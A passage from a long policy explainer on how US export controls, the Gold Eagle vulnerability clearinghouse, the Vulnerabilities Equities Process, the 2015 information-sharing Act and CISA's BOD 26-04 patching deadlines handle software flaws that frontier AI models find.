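Export law depends on who is using a technology and where it is going, which are poor guides to the danger from a model that can hack. An American criminal could misuse Fable 5, and a Canadian hospital could use it to find weaknesses in its own network. The June order targeted foreigners but also cut off Americans, because nationality is hard to check online. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to trace every internal tool and automated agent that might call the two models, including through other suppliers' products.

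Defenders lost access too, and even the trusted partners that run critical infrastructure waited two weeks for Mythos 5. Export rules also generally exclude published software, so they would do almost nothing to restrict an American open-weight model once its developer had published it.

The best argument for using such powers anyway is speed. Commerce needed no new regulation, and it could narrow the controls after two weeks and drop them days later. If a model were helping strangers write zero-day exploits, waiting for Congress would be reckless. Just Security suggests that one-off private directives may be Commerce's only option unless the government considers broader safety rules.

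Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts. It argues that every developer's safeguards have some narrow weakness, so withdrawing a model whenever someone finds one would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an interest in making this argument, but nothing public shows how serious a jailbreak must be before Commerce will act. The need to act quickly does not by itself explain why the government could not provide that standard afterwards.

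Mayer Brown proposes a way to make export controls more predictable. Commerce could identify the technical features that concern it and publish them in 0Y521, a holding category in the export rules, so that developers know in advance which models need a licence. The controls would be fairer, but they would still apply only to exports and foreign access. Congress would have to grant any explicit power to pause a release within the United States, and some bills propose emergency orders.

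## Who decides what happens to a flaw once it is reported?

The person or company that finds a flaw decides whom to tell, and the software's maker decides whether and when to fix it. Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse launched in July 2026, sorts reports and passes them on, but nobody has to use it and it cannot order a fix.

When an agency knows of a flaw and the maker does not, the government can tell the maker or keep the flaw secret and use it to spy. Neither the June executive order nor the announcement of Gold Eagle explains how this choice applies to flaws that companies hand over or that turn up in a government test.

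### The existing route

Most finders report a flaw directly to the product's maker. If the maker doesn't answer, or if many products share the faulty code, the finder can ask a coordinator for help. CISA offers this service under express authority from Congress. It takes reports through a website called VINCE (Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment), which CERT/CC runs at Carnegie Mellon University. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), from the law firm K&L Gates, reports that CERT/CC has coordinated disclosures since 1988 and replaced its email system with VINCE in 2020.

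A presentation in Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026) describes how an analyst handles a reported flaw. The analyst first checks that the flaw is new by searching for an existing CVE record and reviewing old cases, then puts the finder in touch with the maker and asks the maker to confirm the flaw. If necessary, a laboratory assesses how much damage the flaw could do. According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, the goal is for the agency, the maker and the finder to publish at the same time.

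Publication depends on two databases, and both have had trouble. One is the CVE Program, which MITRE, a non-profit organisation, runs under a contract with CISA. In April 2025 MITRE warned that the programme's funding was about to run out, and CISA extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment. The programme was still issuing numbers after that extension ended, as Copy Fail received one in April 2026, but this doesn't show how long the funding will last.

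NIST adds analysis to CVE records in its National Vulnerability Database, such as a severity score and a list of affected versions. It fell behind on this work in early 2024. In April 2026 it announced that it would no longer analyse every record and would give priority to flaws that are listed in the KEV catalog or that affect software federal agencies use or software it considers critical. Older unanalysed records no longer have a scheduled date for analysis, so NIST has in effect set much of the backlog aside.

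CISA fills some of the gap. Its *Unlocking Vulnrichment* describes how the agency adds notes to CVE records, including whether a public exploit exists, whether the flaw gives an attacker full control, and whether an attack can be automated. Still, a flaw in an obscure open-source library may now have a CVE number but no independent severity score. A hospital deciding which of 50 updates to install first would have to rely on the software maker's rating, if there is one.

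### What Gold Eagle adds

Section 2(d) of the White House's June order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse was to coordinate scanning for flaws, find and validate them, and help prioritise and distribute patches. Companies would take part voluntarily.

The White House (2026) followed with its launch statement on 14 July. The statement names the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon as the agencies involved but does not mention the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon. It describes the system as using the government's "existing authorities and resources", which suggests that Gold Eagle started without new money from Congress.

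The statement credits open-source partners and infrastructure companies without naming them. WaterISAC, through which water utilities share information about threats, is one participant, according to its *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*, and utilities can also apply by email to join directly. McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative* noted after the launch that the system was not open to the public. Officials also plan to search for flaws themselves, using closed models including Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

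Accounts differ on how reports move through the system. The most reliable is probably CISA's own explanation in August, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. It describes Gold Eagle as software that takes in large numbers of AI-generated reports, validates them and removes duplicates. Reports that qualify for coordinated disclosure then become cases in VINCE. The law firm Steptoe instead says that reports enter VINCE first and then go to Gold Eagle. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* presents VINCE as a new platform, although it is six years old.

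| Step | Existing route | Gold Eagle's intended contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Each finder chooses what to search | Participants avoid searching the same code |
| Intake | The maker, or CISA through VINCE | A second channel for AI-generated reports in bulk |
| Removing duplicates | An analyst checks CVE records and old cases | Software does this for many reports at once |
| Validation | The maker confirms the flaw | Checks before the maker receives the report |
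| Ranking | Makers, CISA and NIST each rate flaws | One order of priority, by a method not yet public |
| Repair | The maker writes the patch | Government and industry engineers can help |
| Distribution | The maker releases the patch | Targeted warnings and patches for operators |

The coordinated scanning is new, but intake and ranking largely duplicate existing work, and their main benefit would be speed. CISA tells people with traditional reports to keep using VINCE, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

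Removing duplicates could save maintainers a lot of time, but only if most finders take part. Suppose five companies find the same 30 flaws in an open-source project, and each report takes two hours to check. If the companies report separately, the maintainers face 150 reports and 300 hours of work. If all five use Gold Eagle, it can merge the reports into 30, which take 60 hours. If two of the five go straight to the maintainers, the total is back up to 180 hours. (Spotting a duplicate is usually quicker than checking a new flaw, so the real savings would be smaller.)

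Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security and has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, makes the same point in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026): "deconfliction only works on the people inside the tent". She thinks coordinating the government's own scans is a more realistic aim.

### The case against a new clearinghouse

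Outsiders cannot yet tell whether Gold Eagle works. The launch statement said that it had begun to receive and rank flaws, but gave no numbers for reports, confirmed flaws or patches. At the end of July, K&L Gates noted that officials had not explained how companies could join, or how the programme would set priorities and keep submissions confidential. CISA's August account partly explained how to join but said little about priorities or confidentiality. Moussouris wants the Treasury to record a baseline now, because otherwise nobody will know later whether the programme helped. Useful measures would include the time from report to patch and the share of reports that software makers reject.

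Critics also object to the Treasury being in charge. It has some reason to be involved, because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. But it has no experience coordinating disclosures, and it lacks the decades-long relationship that CERT/CC has with researchers and software makers. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security firm Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the government should instead restaff CISA, which Congress assigned the job.

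Staffing could be a problem at the next stage too. Moussouris says CERT/CC does not have enough analysts for a programme of this size, so reports might wait weeks or months in VINCE. Luta Security argues that a disclosure programme needs the capacity to process the reports it receives. Software can merge 150 reports into 30, but someone must still find the right maintainer for each flaw and agree on a publication date.

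Findings that nobody has reviewed are probably still worth validating, even if security firms' reports no longer need it. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security firm Chainguard, considers the worry about false reports "probably a bit outdated", because users of Mythos and similar models have become better at filtering them out. But curl's maintainers rejected over half of the published reports that Anthropic's automated service sent them in October, two months after Lorenc spoke.

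Lorenc sees more value in telling operators which flaws matter and what to do about them. The government, unlike an open-source maintainer, knows which industries foreign hackers are targeting. A water utility that can't patch a custom control system could also learn another way to reduce the risk. This seems to be Gold Eagle's strongest purpose, though CISA already publishes such advice and could expand it without a Treasury-led programme.

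Meanwhile, IBM and Red Hat have set up their own hub, Lightwell, the Linux Foundation has set up Akrites, and Chainguard has set up Athena. Nobody has settled how these hubs will work together. Lorenc expects that anyone who finds a flaw will need a flowchart showing whom to tell and in what order.

A central store of unpatched flaws is also an attractive target, because a thief who broke into Gold Eagle or VINCE might find flaws in products from hundreds of makers, rather than from just one as with a maker's own bug tracker. A White House official told reporters in July that Gold Eagle's administrators were still building a way to distribute details of flaws without leaks. CERT/CC has handled confidential reports for decades, but probably never so many at once.

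### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

A spy agency could also want the flaws in such a store. Federal agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a maker about a flaw or keep it secret for intelligence, law enforcement or military use. The current charter, which the White House published in November 2017, is a policy rather than a statute, so a President can change it without asking Congress.

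The NSA defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, and both often run the same software. Reporting a flaw in Windows protects American networks but closes a way into foreign ones. The NSA reportedly kept one Windows flaw secret for years and built an exploit for it, known as EternalBlue. Hackers published the exploit in April 2017, a month after Microsoft issued a patch. In May, the WannaCry attack used it to disrupt British hospitals and companies around the world. In January 2020, by contrast, the NSA told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checks digital certificates, and publicly took credit for the report.

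Under the 2017 charter, an agency must submit any flaw that is newly discovered and not publicly known. A flaw counts as publicly known once its maker is aware of it. The process then works as follows:

1. The agency sends a description and a recommendation to the secretariat, which the NSA runs.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies, which have five business days to agree or object.
3. If talks fail, a review board decides, by majority vote if necessary. An agency that still objects can take the dispute to the National Security Council.
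4. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency should tell the maker within seven business days where possible. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it must reconsider each year.

The board includes the State, Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce and Defense departments, the CIA, and the offices that oversee intelligence and the federal budget. It can also take steps short of disclosing a flaw, such as advising certain operators how to protect themselves without revealing it.

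The charter favours disclosure unless there is an overriding reason for secrecy. On the defensive side, the board considers how widely people use the product, how much harm an attack could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence or police work, taking into account whether agencies could get the same information another way. It also considers the damage to relations with industry and foreign partners if the government's knowledge of the flaw became public.

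Frontier models affect several of these factors. If other people have a 5% chance each year of finding a secret flaw, the chance that someone finds it within five years is 23%. If AI raises the annual chance to 30%, the five-year chance rises to 83%. A model that easily finds new flaws also makes each secret flaw easier to replace. Both effects strengthen the case for disclosure. However, AI also speeds up exploit development, which makes it riskier to tell a maker whose customers are slow to install patches.

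Agreements with partners and sensitive operations can exempt a flaw from the usual review, but these exceptions are hard to assess because the details are in a classified annex. Agencies keep their own records of these flaws and report them to the board's chair. The charter also leaves out poorly configured systems, which a model may well find in a test.

Since the end of 2019, a statute has required annual reports on the process to the congressional intelligence committees, including an unclassified count of disclosures. According to the first public count, the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which had gone through the process in an earlier year. The number of flaws withheld is classified, so outsiders cannot calculate the share disclosed. The count does show how small the process has been. By November 2026, Anthropic alone had reported more than 5,000 flaws to open-source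 maintainers. A board that considers flaws one by one could not keep up if an agency found them at that rate.

### Flaws from government tests and from Gold Eagle

Neither the White House's June order nor the statement launching Gold Eagle mentions the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The testing framework might, but the White House has not released it. The best available guide is therefore the wording of the 2017 charter, under which whether the process applies depends on what the government knows rather than on who built the tool that found the flaw.

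Suppose the NSA tests an unreleased model and the model finds an unknown flaw in a widely used web browser. The charter appears to require the NSA to submit the flaw, because the browser's maker does not know about it. An exception could apply if the agreement with the AI developer counts as a partner agreement. The June order does not specify whether its terms on confidentiality and use cover flaws in other companies' products. A developer could insist on a clause requiring prompt disclosure to the browser's maker, but no such clause is public.

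If the AI developer finds the flaw in its own test and tells the browser's maker before briefing officials, the flaw already counts as publicly known under the charter, so the board has nothing to decide. If the developer tells only the government, the charter probably applies.

A flaw sent to Gold Eagle falls between these cases. The clearinghouse exists to get flaws fixed, so keeping one secret would defeat its purpose. But if the finder has not told the maker, agencies could know about it for days or weeks before the maker does. The Treasury, Homeland Security and the Pentagon help run Gold Eagle and sit on the review board. No public rule stops them from proposing to keep a submitted flaw secret, or sets a deadline for telling the maker.

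K&L Gates raises a related concern about Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which includes CERT/CC. The institute is a federally funded research centre, a type of organisation designed to handle companies' secrets without competing with them. Such centres must disclose their affairs fully to their sponsors, and the institute's sponsor is the Pentagon. K&L Gates suggests that this duty could conflict with the confidentiality submitters expect. The firm does not claim that the institute passes reports to the NSA, and there is no public evidence that it does.

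Telling the maker about a flaw doesn't remove the conflict either. The charter governs whether the government discloses a flaw, so it barely covers flaws that the maker knows about but hasn't fixed. An intelligence agency could use such a flaw until it was patched, and most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported still had no known patch in early November. The government could reassure finders by publishing rules that require Gold Eagle to tell the maker within a fixed number of days and bar agencies from using submitted flaws for intelligence. Until then, a finder who wants to be sure that the maker hears about a flaw should report it to the maker first.

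### What the 2015 Act protects

A company also takes a legal risk when it shares information about a flaw. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces that risk for companies that voluntarily share defensive measures, such as a fix, or "cyber threat indicators", which include security vulnerabilities. The Act covers sharing with the government and between companies.

The main protections, as *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* and K&L Gates describe them, are:

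- **Lawsuits:** nobody can sue a company for sharing information in the way the Act allows.
- **Public records:** the government does not have to release the information under the Freedom of Information Act.
- **Competition law:** rival companies can exchange information about threats without breaking antitrust rules.
- **Legal privilege:** a company that shares information does not give up its right to keep related legal communications private.
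- **Regulators:** agencies generally cannot use the information to punish the company that provided it.

The Act also limits what agencies may do with the information. The permitted purposes are mainly to protect computer systems, identify threats and flaws, and prevent or prosecute certain serious crimes. They do not include breaking into a foreign government's network to collect intelligence. For flaws that companies share under the Act, these limits restrict the NSA more firmly than the 2017 charter does, because only Congress can change them.

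The protections apply only if a company removes personal information unrelated to the threat. A company that shares information with the government must usually also go through a process run by Homeland Security to be protected from lawsuits. K&L Gates warns companies not to assume that a report sent through a university's platform qualifies. A White House official told reporters that the Act makes Gold Eagle possible, but a court might not agree.

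The Act protects the sharing of information about a flaw, but if criminals used the flaw to steal customers' data, the customers could still sue the software's maker over the product. The Act also leaves contracts in place, so a bank that has promised a supplier not to disclose problems in the supplier's software may need the supplier's permission before telling Gold Eagle.

In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former federal security official now at Keeper Security, says companies may hesitate to report flaws that have no fix. He wants companies that report them to have clearer protection from legal and regulatory consequences. This would probably encourage reporting, but if the protection covered the flaw as well as the report, a careless company could escape responsibility by reporting a problem it should have prevented.

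Independent researchers also worry that the way they found the flaw may have broken the law. Under Justice Department policy since May 2022, federal prosecutors should not bring Computer Fraud and Abuse Act charges over good-faith security research. K&L Gates points out that the policy does not stop private lawsuits or state prosecutions, and that any administration can change it.

### What happens if the Act lapses again

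At the start of December 2026 the Act was in force, but only until 11 December. Congress originally gave it ten years, which ended on 30 September 2025. Since then it has lapsed twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026), and Congress has revived it with short extensions. The latest extension, in a stopgap spending law that Trump signed on 2 September, set the 11 December expiry date (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

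The House has passed a longer renewal in Section 1706 of its annual defence policy bill, which would keep the Act in force through 2035, add a definition of AI and update the sharing procedures, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. A coalition of 35 business associations supports the renewal. The Senate has not begun debating its own version of the bill, after a vote to proceed failed in July over unrelated military issues. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, also insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

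Another stopgap could extend the Act again, but in early December Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'* described budget negotiations as unfinished. The White House official who discussed Gold Eagle in July said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if the Act expired.

Sharing a flaw would remain legal after the Act lapsed. The Act expressly preserves protection for anything done before the expiry date, so information that companies had already shared would stay protected, but new reports would not be. A bank that found a flaw in its payment software on 14 December would have to ask its lawyers whether a regulator could use the report against it, whether a journalist could obtain the report through a records request, and whether warning rival banks might raise antitrust problems.

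The bank could instead submit the flaw under the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information program, an older scheme that shields qualifying submissions from records requests and regulatory use. Gold Eagle's operators could also offer some confidentiality by contract, though a contract could not stop an outsider from suing. Or the bank could tell the software's maker directly, as finders did long before 2015, but without the Act's protection. Its lawyers might take several days to approve any of these options.

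## Whom do CISA's patching directives and guidance bind?

CISA's patching directives bind federal civilian agencies. Private companies must meet the same deadlines only if a contract or a federal certification programme requires it. The current directive, BOD 26-04 of 10 June 2026, gives agencies as little as three days to fix the most dangerous flaws, and a flaw can qualify for that deadline before anyone has exploited it. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the deadlines, so nobody yet knows how many can.

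### The law behind the directives

CISA explains that section 3553 of title 44 of the U.S. Code lets the Secretary of Homeland Security develop directives and oversee how agencies carry them out, and that section 3554 requires agencies to comply. The directives must implement policies and standards from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

This power exists to protect federal information and systems, so it does not extend to anyone else's. A Department of Veterans Affairs hospital must follow BOD 26-04, but a private hospital with the same software need not. Besides national security systems, the law excludes certain Pentagon and intelligence agency systems, which Congress put under the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, respectively.

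According to *CISA tells govt agencies to patch critical exploited flaws in 3 days*, the directive covers federal systems hosted by outside companies, including in commercial clouds. But the legal duty falls on the agency, which has to get the company to do the work.

### Four questions and sixteen combinations

To find its deadline, an agency answers four questions about each flaw on each machine. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* defines them as follows:

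- **Public exposure:** can untrusted people reach the machine over a public network such as the internet?
- **KEV status:** is the flaw in CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- **Automation:** can an attacker reliably automate every step from finding a target to exploiting the flaw?
- **Technical impact:** does the attacker gain total control of the software (or all the information on the system), or only partial control?

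CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for every CVE record. Each agency has to work out exposure itself, because that depends on the machine. The same flaw can therefore have different deadlines on two machines in one office.

| | Partial control, not automatable | Partial control, automatable | Total control, not automatable | Total control, automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In KEV, exposed** | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days and check | 3 days and check |
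| **In KEV, not exposed** | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| **Not in KEV, exposed** | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| **Not in KEV, not exposed** | Next upgrade | 60 days | Next upgrade | 60 days |

"Check" means forensic triage, a quick investigation of whether someone has already broken into the machine. "Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild.

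The three-day deadline applies to flaws that meet any three of the four criteria, as Chris Butera, CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, told reporters, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. Most press coverage described it as applying to flaws that meet all four. Some guides for practitioners also contain errors. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), from a company that sells tools for managing vulnerabilities, puts every KEV flaw that gives total control in the three-day group, but CERT/CC's table allows 14 days for such a flaw if the machine isn't exposed and the attack can't be automated. A second published copy of the table, in Netzer's *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), matches CERT/CC's on all 16 combinations.

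### Three flaws worked through

Suppose an AI model finds a flaw in remote-access software that lets anyone on the internet take over the server without a password. The software's maker releases a patch and a CVE record, and nobody has seen an attack. On an exposed server, the flaw meets three criteria, so the agency has three days to patch it, the shortest deadline, even before the flaw enters the KEV catalog.

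The OpenBSD flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found is less urgent. It lets an outsider crash a machine, which counts as partial control, and an attacker could probably automate the attack. The patching deadline would be 14 days for an exposed machine and 60 days for an internal one.

Copy Fail, the Linux flaw from spring 2026, gives an attacker total control of a machine, but only if they already have some access to it. Because they must first get in another way, the flaw is probably not automatable. It is in the KEV catalog, so agencies have 14 days to patch it on an internal machine, or three days on an exposed one, which they must also check.

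| Flaw | Exposed, before KEV listing | Internal, before KEV listing | Exposed, after listing | Internal, after listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote takeover (invented) | 3 days | 60 days | 3 days and check | 3 days and check |
| OpenBSD crash | 14 days | 60 days | 3 days | 14 days |
| Copy Fail | 14 days | Next upgrade | 3 days and check | 14 days |

CISA's own answers about automation and impact could differ from those assumed here, but real listings seem to follow the same logic. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) reports that CISA allowed two weeks to patch a 2015 flaw in libuser, a Linux library. That flaw, too, helps only an attacker who is already on the machine. CISA allowed three days for a SQL Server flaw that attackers can use remotely.

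The most questionable result in the table is that agencies could have left Copy Fail unpatched on internal machines until the next upgrade, as long as no one had exploited it. Attackers who have broken into a network need this kind of flaw to take full control of a machine. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, one of the two earlier directives, warned that attackers gain a foothold with one flaw and then use others to increase their access. Mythos Preview has combined flaws this way too. The matrix rates each flaw separately, so an agency could follow it and still leave open the last step of an attack. An agency can always patch sooner than the directive requires, but one short of staff may treat the maximum time allowed as its target.

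The matrix also doesn't help with a flaw that is still confidential, because an agency generally cannot look up a flaw before it has a public CVE record and cannot install a patch that doesn't exist. In *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, the law firm Wiley points out that CISA's guidance does not address flaws without a patch. Most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers by November had no patch. Wiley also warns that information about automation and impact may be incomplete or hard to verify. For a flaw not yet on the KEV list, a three-day deadline depends on that information, so an agency may not know that the deadline applies if CISA publishes the information late.

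### Looking for an intruder who is already inside

A patch stops new attackers from using a flaw but usually does not remove one who has already got in. CISA gave this as its reason for requiring forensic triage, according to *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026). Older CISA figures in BOD 22-01 support this reasoning. Of the flaws that attackers were known to have used, 42% were attacked on the day of disclosure and half within two days. An agency that met a three-day deadline could still have patched those flaws after attacks had begun, though not necessarily on its own systems.

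CISA's implementation guidance has a timetable for the triage, counted from the moment the flaw enters the KEV catalog. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* sets out the steps:

1. Within 2 hours, the agency decides whether the flaw needs triage. If so, it calls in a response team and sets up communications that don't depend on systems an intruder may control.
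2. Between 2 and 24 hours, it saves evidence that would vanish if the machine lost power, such as the contents of memory, and then installs the critical patches.
3. Between 6 and 24 hours, it begins to contain the affected systems.
4. Between 24 and 48 hours, it looks for signs of unauthorised access, stolen data or movement to other machines.
5. Between 48 and 72 hours, it writes a report and decides whether to escalate.

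The order matters because installing a patch often means restarting the machine, which erases its memory and could destroy evidence the agency needs. The hours are recommended, while the triage itself and the three-day limit are mandatory. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) notes that the directive links to NIST's guide to forensic techniques, SP 800-86, and expects the guide to form part of the basis for this work.

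Agencies do not have to check for signs of compromise when a flaw is outside CISA's catalog of exploited flaws, even if they must patch it within three days. CISA has said it lists a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers have used it, but it may not learn of an attack until much later. An agency that patched an exposed server in early July and saw the flaw listed in late July would have good reason to check whether attackers got in before the patch.

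### What changed from the earlier directives

BOD 26-04 replaced two directives that had set different deadlines for overlapping groups of flaws. *BOD 19-02* (2019) covered serious flaws that CISA's scans found on internet-accessible systems. BOD 22-01 (2021) created the KEV catalog.

| | BOD 19-02 | BOD 22-01 | BOD 26-04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Systems covered** | Internet-accessible | Exposed and internal | Exposed and internal |
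| **Flaws covered** | Critical or high severity | In the KEV catalog | In the KEV catalog or other CVE records |
| **Usual deadline** | 15 days if critical, 30 if high | Two weeks, or six months for CVE numbers from before 2021 | 3, 14 or 60 days, or next upgrade |
| **Needs evidence of an attack** | No | Yes | No |
| **Check for compromise** | No | No | For some KEV flaws |

The hypothetical remote-takeover flaw would have had no patching deadline under BOD 22-01 until attackers used it. Under BOD 19-02, the agency would have had 15 days to fix the flaw if CISA's scanner had found it and it was rated critical. Those ratings came mainly from NIST's National Vulnerability Database, which no longer analyses every record. BOD 26-04 depends on CISA's own answers instead, which avoids NIST's backlog but gives CISA more work.

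CISA presents the new directive as a way to "patch smarter, not harder", with faster work on dangerous flaws and permission to defer the rest. But the matrix doesn't extend the usual deadlines for flaws in the KEV catalog. Agencies get at most 14 days to fix them, which was already the default for recent flaws; older ones previously had six months. The longer deadlines are for flaws outside the catalog. For example, a critical flaw on an exposed machine can now get 60 days instead of 15 if it gives only partial control and an attacker can't automate its use. Agencies may also relax internal rules that were stricter than CISA's.

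However, some internal flaws that nobody has exploited now have a 60-day deadline, and neither older directive set a deadline for them. Whether an agency has less work will depend on its mix of flaws and its previous policies.

### How the deadlines reach private companies

The contract reviews that BOD 26-04 requires can extend these duties to companies that run systems for agencies. Wiley expects contracting officers to start adding the requirements to statements of work. Until they do, an agency may have three days to fix a system while the contractor that runs it has a month.

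FedRAMP, the federal programme that certifies cloud services for government use, will make new rules on finding and fixing flaws compulsory for cloud providers on 7 December 2026. It had planned to do so on 1 June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. According to its notice of 16 June (FedRAMP, 2026), providers that miss the new date can keep their certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective plan, with notice to all agencies. FedRAMP will then revoke the certification of any that still don't comply.

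FedRAMP concluded that monthly scans, which most of its older certified services rely on, are no longer sufficient. A service that scans every 30 days takes 15 days on average to notice a flaw that appears at a random time, which is five times the shortest deadline for fixing one.

The cloud rules resemble BOD 26-04. Providers must assess whether attackers can reach a flaw over the internet and must assume that attackers can automate its use unless there is evidence otherwise. In CISA's matrix, that assumption would cut the deadline for an exposed flaw that gives attackers total control from 14 days to three, even if no one has exploited it yet. This is a sensible default when AI models are making attacks easier to automate, although it will sometimes make providers patch faster than necessary.

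FedRAMP also gives providers more flexibility by letting them reduce the danger from a flaw without fully repairing it, for instance by making the flaw unreachable from the internet. Providers must fix KEV flaws on CISA's timetable unless they have valid technical reasons not to. FedRAMP says CISA has confirmed that following FedRAMP's rules will meet or exceed the expectations set in the directive.

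The deadlines are advice for everyone else. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, urged all organisations to adopt similar practices. CISA's earlier *Remediate Vulnerabilities for Internet-Accessible Systems* also recommended the 15-day deadline for critical flaws to organisations in general. A water utility or a bank could use the new matrix fairly easily, since CISA publishes the answers to three of its four questions and the operator needs to know only which of its machines are exposed.

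Wiley worries that people will mistake the matrix for a schedule every organisation must follow, and calls the timelines "bordering on unrealistic". The warning is fair for a small company with no night staff, but the matrix would still help such a company decide what to fix first, even if each fix took twice as long as the matrix allows.

### Guidance on finding flaws and writing safer software

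CISA's broader advice addresses the period before a patch exists. Its Vulnerability Review examines the root causes of insecure software and is meant to establish a baseline before AI-enabled discovery becomes more common, according to NASCUS's *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates*. The review promotes "Secure by Design", the principle that makers should prevent flaws during development instead of leaving customers to deal with them, and recommends the BOD 26-04 criteria for deciding what to fix first.

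In TechFinitive's *CISA issues guidance on how organisations can handle the “Patch Apocalypse”*, Todd Schell of the software company Ivanti gives similar advice about the growing number of patches. He would look for known attacks and internet exposure, because a high severity score alone is a poor guide.

NIST's Secure Software Development Framework gives software makers more detailed guidance on building software securely, handling reports of flaws and finding their root causes so that the same mistakes don't recur. NIST added a companion document for developers of AI models in 2024. Private software makers don't have to follow either document unless a contract with a customer requires it.

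CISA requires only federal civilian agencies to publish a disclosure policy. None of this guidance compels an AI developer to search other people's software for flaws or to report any its models find.

BOD 26-04 therefore limits how long an agency can take to install a patch, but not how long the software's maker can take to write it. In the remote-takeover example, the agency gets three days to install the patch. If the maker needs three months to write it, the exposed server could remain vulnerable for that long without the agency missing its deadline, though a cautious agency would take the server offline or restrict access once it learned of the flaw.

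### Whether agencies can fix a flaw in three days

Agencies got 180 days to prepare. They had to update their policies and automate their reports to CISA immediately, and revise their procedures within 60 days. By 7 December they must also identify and label every machine that outsiders can reach. This inventory may be harder than the patching, because an agency that has lost track of a server cannot work out the deadline for patching it.

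CISA bases its claim that the deadlines are practical partly on an analysis of one large agency. Butera said that only 1% of the agency's vulnerabilities fell in the three-day group, while 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. CISA had also discussed the new timelines with a few agencies beforehand. Butera told AFCEA that CISA chose three days rather than 24 hours because three days was achievable.

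Even at one percent, an agency with 500,000 unpatched instances of flaws across its machines would have 5,000 to fix in three days. The share could grow if AI models find more remote-takeover flaws or make more attacks automatable. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent. He said on LinkedIn that he doubted more than a hundred agencies could keep up that pace today.

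The record under the earlier directives is mildly encouraging. In BOD 19-02, CISA said that a 2015 directive with a 30-day limit had substantially reduced the number of critical flaws left open for more than 30 days. FedTech's *DHS Order Requires Agencies More Quickly Patch Critical IT Vulnerabilities* (2019) reported that a Homeland Security official thought the 15-day limit, introduced months earlier, also seemed to be working. Both assessments came from the department that issued the directives, and neither shows that agencies could patch within three days.

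CISA officials cited Verizon's more recent finding that organisations in general fully fixed only 26% of KEV vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full fix was 43 days, about three times the longest deadline that BOD 26-04 allows for a KEV flaw. Most of those organisations had no legal duty to patch, so agencies may do better.

Patching quickly is also risky because a faulty patch can stop a system from working. CISA allowed for this in BOD 22-01, under which it would remove a flaw from the KEV catalog if the maker's update caused a serious problem with a greater impact than the flaw, and restore it once the maker had fixed the update. An agency with three days to patch can test the update on a few machines before installing it everywhere, but it could easily miss a fault that appears only when the payroll system runs at the end of the month.

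An agency can sometimes get more time to patch a machine by taking it off the internet. Inside Privacy notes that the deadline changes with the facts, so an agency that disconnected a server with the remote-takeover flaw would have 60 days instead of three, provided the flaw was not yet in the KEV catalog. Once the flaw was listed, the limit would be three days even on an internal machine. Disconnecting a system also interrupts service if the public uses it to apply for benefits or file documents.

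An agency that misses a deadline faces little formal punishment. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that BOD 22-01 required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise those that were late. Under BOD 19-02, an agency with overdue flaws had three working days to complete a plan explaining the delay, and CISA could raise the matter with the agency's senior officials. CISA also sent OMB monthly reports, which could influence budgets. Under BOD 26-04, CISA will report each year to OMB, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the National Cyber Director.

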